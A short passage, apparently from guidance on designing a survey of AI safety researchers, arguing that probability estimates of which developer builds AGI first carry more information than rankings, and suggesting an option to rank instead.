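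People who dislike percentages could rank developers instead. Ruth could say she would rather Anthropic built AGI first than OpenAI, without claiming to know either probability. But she would give the same ranking whether her probabilities were 55% and 35% or 55% and 54%, and a donor would want to know which. Rankings also can't be combined with developer weights to check the overall answer. An organiser can work out a ranking from probabilities but can't work out probabilities from a ranking, so people who are willing to give probabilities should do so.

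So that nobody has to invent a number, the form should let people skip items 2 to 6 and instead rank the developers they feel able to compare, explaining their reasons in item 7. The organiser can then report how many people chose this option, alongside the probabilities from everyone else. If most of the field preferred to rank, a precise average from the few who gave probabilities would be a poor summary of what AI safety researchers think.
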